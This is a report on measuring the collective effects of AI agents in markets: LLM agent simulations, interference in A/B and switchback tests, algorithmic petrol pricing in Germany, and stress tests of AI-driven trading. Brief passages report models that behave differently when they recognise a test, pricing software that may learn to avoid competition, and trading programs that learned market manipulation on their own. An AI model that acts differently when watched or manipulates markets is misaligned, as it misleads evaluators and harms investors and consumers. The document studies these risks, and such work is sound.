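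With more tourists, total revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance, so they made up 20% of revenue instead of 90%. About 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items changed price, with or without the extra tourists. When 20 agents were each given 5,000 rupees directly, they still held 96.7% of the money almost two weeks later, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of such a windfall.

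Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly sticky by design. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. The cause could be the agents' judgement or a tool they seldom thought to use, so the result does not establish that an economy run by AI would starve its workers.

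The length of a run also affects the results. After two simulated weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after twelve weeks and 0.75 after twenty-six, although the last figure comes from a single run. Replacing the model changed every outcome the researchers measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but the comparison used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect.

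### Agents as themselves and agents as people

The low spending in Lakeside would be a serious flaw in a forecast of how Nepalese households behave. If the town's residents were actually going to let these agents spend their money, it would be a finding about how the agents behave once deployed. Most population tests include some agents that owners will deploy and others that stand in for human customers, workers or officials. Only the stand-ins need to resemble people, while the rest need to match the product.

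This distinction matters when the agents in a test are identical copies. If a fleet will run on one model, its agents should behave like copies of that model in the test. But copies are too uniform to substitute for people. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that the responses of model agents varied 20 to 300 times less than those of humans. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used agents to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. On one network, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and simulated agents 29%, and cooperation declined and then levelled off in both groups. But the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents, and the agents responded differently to what their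 neighbours had done. The similar averages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had picked this model from nine for its close match to the human average.

Missing people can also change how the remaining agents behave. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment in which customers judge a product partly by the length of the queue. A short queue is a bad sign if some customers are well informed, because they would have joined it for a good product. None of the tested models fully reproduced the human results. The informed agents may never have produced the signal, even if the uninformed ones might have been able to read it. For the same reason, a test of the contract market needs insurers who refuse risky cargo, courts that hear disputes and managers who overrule their agents, or fair approximations of them. Without these, the test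 may show an unfair rule lasting for months when a single lawsuit would have ended it.

### Wording and suspicion

Small changes in wording can affect the outcome more than the choice of rules. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts described every agent as strategic and payoff-maximising, some in a paragraph and others in a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game made little difference.

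Owners of real agents will write instructions as paragraphs, lists and everything in between, so an evaluator should collect instructions from likely customers and give the simulated population the same variety. A researcher who wants to explain human cooperation should distrust a result that depends on whether the instructions use bullet points, but the same result can matter to an evaluator because real instructions will vary in this way.

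Software faults can also be mistaken for an agent's behaviour. In the Lakeside study, an error in the serving software corrupted 16% to 35% of one model's actions until the researchers fixed it. A simplified check with three tools had shown 100% success, so the researchers recommend replaying recorded requests from the full system instead.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that they may then behave differently than in deployment. An evaluator can search the agents' written reasoning for signs that they suspect a test. *Trilemma* (2026) counts a passage if it calls the situation an experiment, treats the other characters as invented or mentions an outside grader. It does not count passages in which an agent suspects a colleague of testing it or calls a hard decision "a test of my judgement". If the collective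 result differs between runs with and without such passages, the evaluator should report both results. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that suspecting a test had no effect, because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

Flint and colleagues asked each model to predict what "Player 1" would do, partly to avoid triggering safety responses. The answers are therefore predictions of another player's choices, and a model acting for a real owner might choose differently.

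### When a simulated result is credible

Realistic-looking agents are not enough to validate a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that many simulations with language models rested only on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable. They recommend testing for *operational validity*, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, within the range of situations where people will use it. Checks on the software cannot establish this. Regmi and colleagues accounted for every rupee at every recorded hour, which rules out bookkeeping errors but does not show that their simulated economy resembles a real one.

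For the contract market, the evaluator could begin with a pilot of 40 firms and record the simulation's predictions beforehand. Predicting only which insurance rule will win is a weak test, because a random guess would be right half the time. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a stricter approach, pattern-oriented modelling, in which a simulation must reproduce several observed patterns at once. In this market, the patterns could be the weekly share of contracts under each rule, the rate of failed negotiations and the difference in costs between large and small firms. The evaluator should not tune the simulation to the figures used to test it, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

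Agreement with a 40-firm pilot does not validate a simulation's forecast for 400 firms, because group size can greatly affect the outcome. The evaluator should run the simulation with 40, 100, 200 and 400 agents and check whether the result changes direction. If it does, the pilot is not a good test of the 400-firm market, and the market should grow in stages, with new predictions before each stage.

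A simulation's conclusion should also hold under reasonable changes in wording, models and starting conditions. Ye and colleagues suggest stating the claim and the planned changes in advance, then classifying the result as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on implementation, or inconclusive. They ask for the strongest checks when a simulation will guide policy.

Even a robust result is usually better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates the market for AI evaluations, limits its claims to patterns for this reason. The evaluator of the contract market might reasonably say that small firms are likely to bear more of the insurance cost as the number of agents grows, but would need evidence from the market itself to say that they will pay 14% more.

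## Measuring market-wide effects in live deployments

Companies usually run an A/B test to find out what a new system does in a live market. They give the system to a random half of the users, the *treated* group, and compare its results with everyone else's. The comparison is sound if each user's result depends only on whether that user has the system, but users who share a market affect one another. Suppose a holiday-rental site gives a pricing assistant to 500 of its 1,000 hosts in a month when 1,000 guests will book no matter how many hosts have it. If the treated hosts get 600 bookings and the others 400, the test shows a gain of 50%. The treated hosts gained 100 bookings only because the others lost 100, so giving all the hosts the assistant would leave the total unchanged.

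*Interference* occurs when treating one unit in an experiment changes the results of other units. A system then has several different effects, and an evaluator has to know which of them a test measures.

### Four effects of one system

Suppose four firms sell the same product, and AI software can cut a firm's cost per unit from 20 to 15. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. Economists call this a Cournot market. At the Nash equilibrium, a firm sells

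q = (100 + sum of its rivals' costs − 4 × its own cost)/5

units and earns a profit of q².

| Firms with the software | Profit of a firm with it | Profit of a firm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 256 |
| 1 | 400 | 225 |
| 2 | 361 | 196 |
| 3 | 324 | 169 |
| 4 | 289 | – |

Let Y(d, g) be a firm's profit, where d is 1 if the firm is treated and 0 if it is not, and g is the share of its rivals that are treated. G is the share that the firm faces in the actual experiment. If the experiment treats two of the four firms, the effects are:

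| Effect | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | average of Y(1, g) − Y(0, g) | 361 − 225 = 136, with one treated rival |
| Spillover | average of Y(0, G) − Y(0, 0) over untreated firms | 196 − 256 = −60 |
| Total effect on the treated | average of Y(1, G) − Y(0, 0) over treated firms | 361 − 256 = 105 |
| Global effect | average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 289 − 256 = 33 |

An A/B test subtracts the untreated firms' result (196) from the treated firms' result (361) and gives 165, five times the global effect. This figure is the total effect on the treated firms (105) minus the spillover onto the untreated firms (−60), so the untreated firms' losses make the software look better.

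If the software costs 50 per firm, the test suggests a net gain of 115. Each firm gains by buying it, since the direct effect is at least 120 however many rivals have it. But as in the ten-system case, each firm is worse off once all four have bought it, earning 289 − 50 = 239 instead of 256. Customers gain because the price falls from 36 to 32, so the global effect on profit is only part of the combined outcome.

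### Firms that learn by trial and error

Real firms rarely calculate an equilibrium. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, simulated similar markets in which each firm used Q-learning to learn how much to sell. Some firms received a subsidy of 5 per unit, which raises profit just as cutting unit cost by 5 would. Each market ran for 20,000 periods, and the subsidy began after period 2,500. The outcome was average profit over the last 500 periods.

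The simulation could do something impossible in a real market. From the same starting state and with the same random events, Demiroglu ran each market four times: with no subsidy, with half the firms subsidised, with all of them subsidised, and with one firm's treatment reversed. Comparing these runs gives the true effects on profit per firm:

| Firms in the market | Direct effect | Total effect on the treated | Spillover | Treated minus untreated | Global effect |
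|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 124.6 | 101.5 | −50.0 | 151.5 | 45.6 |
| 6 | 103.4 | 75.4 | −44.0 | 119.5 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 59.8 | −39.7 | 99.5 | 19.2 |

With four firms, subsidising one firm while its rivals' treatment stays fixed raises its profit by 124.6, but subsidising all four raises each firm's profit by only 45.6. Comparing treated with untreated firms gives an estimate of 151.5, more than three times the effect of subsidising all of them. With eight firms, the estimate is more than five times that effect.

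More elaborate statistical methods did not solve the problem. Demiroglu tried five, including before-and-after comparisons and two machine-learning estimators. When a random half of the firms in every market got the subsidy, all five gave estimates within about 1% of the difference between treated and untreated firms.

Even as estimates of the direct effect, they were 12% to 22% too high. A likely reason is that, when two of four firms in a market are treated, each treated firm has one treated rival and each untreated firm has two. In the equilibrium example, the second treated rival lowers an untreated firm's profit from 225 to 196, which accounts for the whole gap between 165 and 136. Demiroglu suggests the same explanation for the learning firms but did not test it.

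Demiroglu does not claim that these numbers apply to real markets. They come from one set of parameters, one policy and firms that have no memory and so cannot punish a rival, and nobody has checked the model against market data. Earlier researchers had already shown that such comparisons miss the global effect. Demiroglu adds how large the error can be when a few learning firms share a market.

### Treating whole markets

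The error has been large enough to reverse a conclusion on a real platform. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm for promoting videos on Weixin Channels, a short-video platform. On one outcome, comparing treated with untreated creators showed a significant improvement, while a benchmark without interference showed a significant decline. The treated videos had received 56% of the exposures instead of the expected 50%, and had reached different kinds of viewers.

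For the benchmark, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate markets, and viewers could see only videos from their own market. One market used only the new algorithm, one used only the old, and the third ran the ordinary test. This design removes competition between treated and untreated videos, but Zhan and colleagues consider it impractical for routine use. Platforms run hundreds of tests at once, and each further split leaves each market with fewer users and less relevant videos. Engineers also have to maintain several versions of the platform. The results may not apply to the full platform if a small market behaves differently from a large one. The researchers therefore built a statistical model of how the algorithm allocates exposure, and its estimates from the ordinary test came close to the benchmark on three outcomes.

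Some companies already operate in separate markets, such as cities, and can randomise which of them get the system, but the sample is then small. Suppose 20 cities get the system and 20 do not, and sales growth varies between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is then 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 points, so only an effect of about 6 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Having millions of customers in each city would hardly help, because the variation is between cities.

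The design assumes that few spillovers cross the boundaries between markets. It typically fails because too many do, for example when drivers follow higher fares into the next city. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) states that suitable boundaries are often hard to find in online marketplaces because the interactions keep changing.

### Switching a market on and off

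A company with a single market can use a *switchback test*, in which the whole market uses the new system in some periods and the old one in others, either alternating or in random order. The test assumes that effects do not carry over from one period to the next.

Carryover can hide most of an effect. Suppose a pricing tool eventually raises prices by 10%, and each day prices move half of the remaining way to their new level. If the company switches the tool on and off every day, prices end up alternating between 6.7% and 3.3% above the old level. The measured effect is then 3.3%, a third of the true one. Switching every two weeks and ignoring the first week of each period would recover almost the full 10%, but would leave only 26 periods a year to compare.

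Habibi and colleagues add that frequent changes can confuse users, especially changes to something as visible as a price. A customer who expects a lower price tomorrow may wait, which creates another carryover effect.

### Randomising buyers and sellers together

In a *two-sided test*, the platform randomises buyers and sellers separately and applies the new system only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. The mixed pairs help to reveal spillovers. Suppose the average number of bookings, scaled so that pairs with neither side treated score 100, is as follows:

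| | Untreated seller | Treated seller |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated buyer | 100 | 97 |
| Treated buyer | 94 | 115 |

Under the definitions in *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (Liu, Shaikh and Toulis, 2026), the buyer spillover is 94 − 100 = −6 and the seller spillover is 97 − 100 = −3. For example, buyers who get free shipping from treated sellers may buy less from untreated sellers. The total effect is 115 − 100 = 15.

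This calculation assumes *local interference*, under which a pair's result depends only on its own treatment, the share of sellers treated for that buyer, and the share of buyers treated for that seller. Pairs with neither side treated then behave as if there were no experiment. But the treated pairs' results reflect the shares used in the test, and might differ if everyone were treated.

The assumption of local interference typically fails when stock is limited. If a treated buyer books a flat, no one else can have it that week, so even the untreated pairs get fewer bookings. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, analysed two ways to estimate the global effect in a model of such a market. The standard method compares the treated pairs with the average of all the other pairs, which gives 115 − 97 = 18 in the table. In their model, this method overestimates small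 effects, while their own method, which uses the mixed pairs to correct for interference, underestimates them. An evaluator could calculate both estimates and treat them as a range, provided the model describes the market fairly well.

Two-sided tests are awkward for prices because different buyers see different prices for the same item. Habibi and colleagues note that the grocery service Instacart ended its item price tests in December 2025 after public criticism. They propose showing everyone the same price for each item and changing only the order of search results, so that some users see the treated items first and others see them last. In simulations based on Expedia hotel searches, this method was less biased than an ordinary test of individual items. The method requires plenty of stock and users who pay most attention to the top of the list.

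### Varying the treated share

A company with several separate markets can treat a different share of the firms in each and see how results change with the share. In the equilibrium example, an evaluator might observe markets where one, two and three of the four firms are treated. A treated firm's profit falls from 400 to 361 to 324 as more firms are treated, and extending this trend in a straight line gives an estimate of about 286 when all four are. An untreated firm's profit rises from 169 to 196 to 225 as fewer rivals have the software, which gives an estimate of about 253 when none do. The difference is 33, the correct global effect, although the evaluator never saw a fully treated or untreated market.

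Demiroglu tested this design with treated shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The machine-learning estimators included the share of treated rivals as a second variable and estimated the global effect as the sum of the two coefficients. With random assignment, the estimates were between 3% too low and 9% too high in markets of four to eight firms. These estimators could not be calculated if every market had the same treated share.

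The design needs many separate markets, random assignment within them, and a pattern that continues beyond the observed shares. When firms' costs and earlier profits influenced who got the subsidy, the estimates for eight-firm markets were about 25% too low. With twelve firms and the same kind of selection, one method estimated a global effect of −6.5 when the true value was 11.2. Demiroglu does not treat this as a fair test of the method because only about half of the twelve-firm markets had settled by the end of the run, but live markets may not have settled either.

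### When a biased test still leads to the right decision

A company that only wants to know whether to launch a feature may not need to remove the bias. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a model of a platform with a limited number of identical listings, such as holiday flats. Customers arrive one at a time, and the platform randomly shows some of them a new feature. The researchers proved that the ordinary significance test keeps its false alarm rate at the chosen level, such as 5%, if the feature is *sign-consistent*, meaning that it never makes booking more likely at some levels of availability and less likely at others.

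A sign-consistent feature can have a global effect of zero only if it changes nothing at any level of availability. Treated and untreated customers then behave identically, so there is no difference for interference to distort. If the feature does change bookings, interference exaggerates the measured difference, which makes the effect easier to detect. An unbiased estimate is possible, but in this model its variance grows exponentially with the number of listings. Johari and colleagues conclude that a platform may make better launch decisions with the biased test.

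A new checkout page is probably sign-consistent. A pricing system may not be if it cuts fares when many drivers are free and raises them when few are, and for such systems the biased test can be arbitrarily worse. The result also concerns bookings rather than revenue or profit, and Johari and colleagues note that tests of price changes can get the sign of the effect on those outcomes wrong. The Weixin reversal does not contradict their theorem, because that test randomised creators instead of customers.

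If the system is expensive, the decision to adopt it depends on the size of its effect as well as the sign. In the four-firm example, the test correctly shows that the software raises profit, but adopting it is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost of 50.

### Petrol stations in Germany

When no one has run an experiment, an evaluator can compare markets that adopted a system to different extents. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. There was no list of the stations that used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

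Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the published version's four markers in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The markers are the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker at each station, the researchers tested each week in the data for a sudden, lasting change and kept the week with the strongest evidence of one. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

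Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't would be unreliable because the two groups differed from the start. The 2021 working-paper version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues), reports that adopters were in denser areas and faced more competition. A manager might also have adopted the software because local conditions were changing, and those changes could affect margins even without the software.

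The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that influences adoption but should affect margins only through adoption. A brand's headquarters can encourage its stations to adopt by providing training and subsidies, and it has little reason to base that decision on conditions at one station. The researchers could not observe headquarters' decisions, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as the instrument. Suppose a brand's support leads an extra 40 of every 100 stations to adopt, and the average margin across all 100 rises by 0.4 cents a litre. The implied effect for a station that adopted because of the support is 0.4 cents / 0.4 = 1 cent a litre.

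In the published version, adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with competitors, which suggests that the software mainly affected competition rather than how well a station predicted its costs or demand.

The comparison of whole markets is the most useful part for measuring a combined outcome. Local markets with two stations had treated shares of none, half or all, and the working paper reports these changes in the average margin:

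| Stations that adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The margin was 8.4 cents when neither station had adopted, so a rise of 3.2 cents is a 38% increase. Pump prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov give an increase of almost 40% for the published version, which combines markets of two and three stations. Margins in those markets also rose only if every station adopted.

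An evaluator who had seen only markets with one adopter or none would have found no increase, and extrapolating linearly from those results would have predicted none under full adoption. A short trial could also have been misleading because the increase took time to develop. In the working paper, the estimated increase after both stations adopted the software was 0.6 cents in the first six months, too small to distinguish from chance, then 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after a year. A test that switched the software on and off every week would almost certainly have missed this increase.

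### How secure is the petrol-station result?

The classification of adopters is the weakest part of the study. One of the vendors named in the trade press, the Danish company a2i Systems, told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 without buying AI software, its stations could still have passed the break tests. The instrument would not correct this error, because the researchers built it from the same tests.

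An alternative instrument based on local broadband quality gave similar but somewhat larger effects on individual stations. Replacing a station's own brand with another brand showed no effect, as it should. These checks make a chance correlation less likely, but the second does not rule out a brand-wide policy change. The broadband data were too coarse to repeat the two-station comparison.

That comparison also rests on few markets. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets in the working paper, about 100 had two adopters by the end of 2018, and fewer had had two adopters for a year. The confidence interval is therefore wide, and the estimate has changed between versions (a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported a 28% increase), so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

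It is even less certain whether the software learned to avoid competition. When both stations had adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, and the more expensive station almost stopped undercutting the cheaper one. This is consistent with systems that deter price cuts by responding to them. However, the researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded, so this selection could explain some of the faster matching.

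The stations' high margins could also have arisen without any punishment, as the UCB programs' high prices did. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall back, even though both firms' algorithms maximise only immediate profit.

The data also do not show whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. If they did, a vendor that pooled its clients' data could have coordinated their prices, whereas separate products would have had to reach high prices independently. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would answer this question and replace the inferred adoption dates with recorded ones.

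## Stress-testing financial markets that rely on AI

Stock-market crashes are rare and affect everyone at once, so researchers cannot compare many separate cases as they could with hundreds of German petrol markets over several years. An evaluator can instead run a *stress test*, which applies an imagined shock to a model of the market and calculates what follows. The main danger is *synchronised selling*, in which many systems respond to falling prices by selling at the same time, which pushes prices down further.

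### How prudent rules deepen a fall

Suppose ten funds each run software that sells the fund's shares once prices have fallen by 10%. The rule makes sense for any one fund because it limits losses. But each fund's sale lowers market prices by another 0.5 percentage points, an externality that none of the ten systems is built to account for. If bad news lowers prices by 9%, no fund sells, but if it lowers them by 10%, all ten sell and the total fall is 15%.

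Now suppose the ten limits are 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. After a 10% shock, the five funds with limits of 10% or less sell, which takes the fall to 12.5%. The fund with a 12% limit then sells too, and the fall stops at 13% instead of 15%. After a 9% shock, however, the varied limits lead to a fall of 11.5% instead of 9%, and after a 20% shock all ten funds sell either way. An evaluator who tried only one size of shock could conclude that varied limits help, do harm or make no difference, depending on the size chosen.

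Trading by formula is older than AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that when the US market crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that sold as prices fell. The flash crash of 2010 briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, which *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) attributes to trading algorithms that used similar rules of thumb.

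### The test step by step

The figures in this example are invented:

1. *Map the systems.* Find out which models and risk rules each firm uses, and how much money follows each rule. Here, AI-managed accounts hold $100 billion of a $1,000 billion share market. For every 1% that prices fall, they sell shares worth $2 billion.
2. *Estimate how correlated their trades are.* Records of earlier falls show that almost all the accounts sell on the same day, so the evaluator treats their sales as simultaneous.
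3. *Apply a shock.* Bad news lowers prices by 5%.
4. *Let the sales move prices.* The accounts sell $10 billion of shares. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2%, prices fall by another 2%.
5. *Repeat until the sales die out.* The 2% fall leads to $4 billion of sales and a further fall of 0.8%, then 0.32%, and so on.
6. *Read off the added loss.* The total fall is 5/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3%, so the accounts' sales added 3.3 points.

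The 0.4 is the *loop gain*, meaning that each 1% fall leads to sales that cause a further 0.4% fall. If twice as many accounts used the rule, the gain would be 0.8 and the total fall 25%, raising the added loss from 3.3 points to 20. At a gain of 1 or more, the formula gives no limit to the fall. Buyers would step in at some price, so that result mainly shows that the simple model no longer applies.

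The fourth step is the most likely to go wrong. An evaluator who estimates price impact on calm days will underestimate it for a crisis, when many buyers withdraw. This error matters because doubling the price impact does as much damage as doubling the number of accounts.

### Counting independent decision-makers

A platform with a million clients might seem to have a million decision-makers whose trades largely cancel out. To see how many it really has, suppose that n agents each make a trade with variance σ², and that any two trades have a correlation of ρ. The average trade then has variance

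σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The bracket is the same factor that measured crowding at the two depots. If N agents traded independently, the variance of their average would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent decision-makers*:

N = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into 1/[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ], which approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
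|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.00 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a million clients' agents are worth two independent investors, and signing up another million changes nothing.

Correlations this high are plausible. Ross and colleagues asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented situations, then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. About half of the remaining variance in a single model's trades was common to the group, and adding more models could not average out that common part. More capable models traded more similarly, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The link with capability is less certain than its p-values suggest, because the 21 pairs in the analysis all come from the same seven models.

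Kohli used this estimate to calculate the effective number for AI investment advice. In that model, 40% of the variation in agents' views is personal to each client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all providers, and clients share the remaining 52% only if they use the same provider. Based on chatbot usage in September 2026, two clients would have the same provider with probability 0.66. The correlation between their agents' views is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49, and the effective number is 2.0. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

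A low effective number is not always bad, because agents may agree on something true. In a simulated market for a single share, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every agent read commentary claiming the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error was then five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures whether they follow instructions from a false source. Still, the result supports including shared misinformation among the shocks.

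### A simulation of AI wealth advice

The most detailed stress test of this kind is Kohli's, from October 2026. Each simulated client has an agent that forms views on 20 large US shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the agents follow a *volatility target*, which means they hold fewer shares when prices swing more. Three in ten follow a loss limit and halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15%.

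| Setting | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns | Real returns, resampled in blocks averaging 20 days | 8,312 trading days, 1990–2022 |
| Clients with the largest provider | 80.5% | Worldwide chatbot usage, September 2026 |
| Effect of sales on prices | Grows with the square root of orders not yet absorbed | Earlier research on price impact |
| Portfolio turnover | About once a year | 75% a year for US households |
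| Agents' share of the market | 5% | A scenario, varied from 1% to 15% |

The main measure, called tail selling here, is the five-day fall caused by agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, at 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% with a 15% share, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem. Because the agents acted faster, tail selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as with a conventional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

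Model concentration did not increase tail selling. When agents share a view, they mostly sell one company's shares to buy another's, so the market as a whole barely moves, whereas a risk rule makes them all sell shares for cash. Concentration did make prices fall further when only one provider's agents received false bad news. Prices fell by as much as 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received the news, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% regardless of concentration.

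Kohli then tested several changes against the 5% baseline, using the same share returns and clients in each comparison:

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Agents use varied settings for their risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' daily trading once their total passes a threshold | −35% (±4) |
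| Slower trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

The 63% cut came from combining the trading cap with varied rules and staged trades. The cap applied on only 0.7% of days in this combination, compared with 14.6% when used alone. The best change depends on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings cut tail selling by 65% and slower trades cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trades cut tail selling by 34%, while the 8% cut from varied settings could have been chance. According to Kohli, varied settings add little here because clients with different proportions of shares already reach the 15% limit at different times.

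Kohli also replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market:

| Episode | Fall without agents | Points added by agents | Points added with all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.48 | −1.11 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.58 | 2.52 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The agents would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.58 percentage points. They would not have deepened the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they would have sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom. A stress test based only on 2008 would therefore have made the agents look harmless.

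### How much depends on the model?

The finding on concentration depends on what the agents have views about. Kohli's agents mostly choose between shares. If a popular model advised its users to leave the stock market altogether, the result would look more like the false-news test, in which a dominant provider did much more damage. Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that when interacting agents share a foundation model, the main concern becomes the whole population of agents rather than any single deployment. Kohli's results limit that argument without refuting it, since they suggest that varying the models would protect against one provider's errors but not against shared risk rules.

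The results also depend on how sales are assumed to affect prices. Under a square-root rule, each extra sale moves prices less than the one before, so a wave of selling tends to weaken, and Kohli found no market share at which the selling became explosive. But when price impact rose in proportion to sales and every agent had a risk rule, tail selling rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the share increased from 5% to 20%. In another variant, where buyers withdrew more sharply under stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

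The replay treats the real prices of 2020 as those of a market without such agents, but real funds with volatility targets were already selling that year. If AI accounts replaced some of those funds, the 2020 estimate of 8.58 points would count part of the selling twice. The simulation also leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell just before them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The margin of error of 1.12 points reflects only random variation between three runs.

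The percentage reductions in tail selling are more reliable than its absolute levels. Tail selling was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, apparently with the same baseline, whereas the combined changes reduced it by 59% to 70% under fourteen alternative assumptions. However, those checks changed one setting at a time in the same model, so they do not validate the model against a real market. Kohli also concludes that the changes have "no measurable cost" to clients. The main comparison shows a small gain, but the fourteen checks are too imprecise to rule out losses of more than 1% a year.

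Finally, the agents follow coded rules and are not language models. Real agents might ignore a risk rule in a crisis, or all rush to sell after the same headline.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Kohli's agents react to prices without trying to exploit one another, but other AI traders could be more strategic. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) summarises research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the Wharton School, on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Accounts with a loss limit or a volatility target often behave this way.

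The ten-fund example shows how this could be profitable. Suppose all the funds have a 10% limit and bad news has lowered prices by 9%. If speculators sell enough to lower prices by one more point, they trigger sales by all ten funds, and the fall reaches 15%. The speculators may then be able to buy the shares back for less than they sold them for. With the varied limits, the same selling by speculators would increase the fall only from 11.5% to 13%. Varied rules might therefore reduce both the accidental selling and the reward for manipulation, although Kohli did not test this.

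Trading software can learn to manipulate a market without anyone instructing it to. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), a trading program trained in a simulated market where its own orders moved prices learned that manipulation was the best strategy. Mizuta points out that a program trained on past prices would not learn this, because past prices do not respond to its orders. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar case from 2023, in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These simulations do not show how often such behaviour occurs in live markets. Still, replaying past prices is not enough for a stress test, which should include at least one profit-seeking system that can learn how its own trades affect the other systems.

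The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) raises the same concern, that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

### What central banks and the FSB have done

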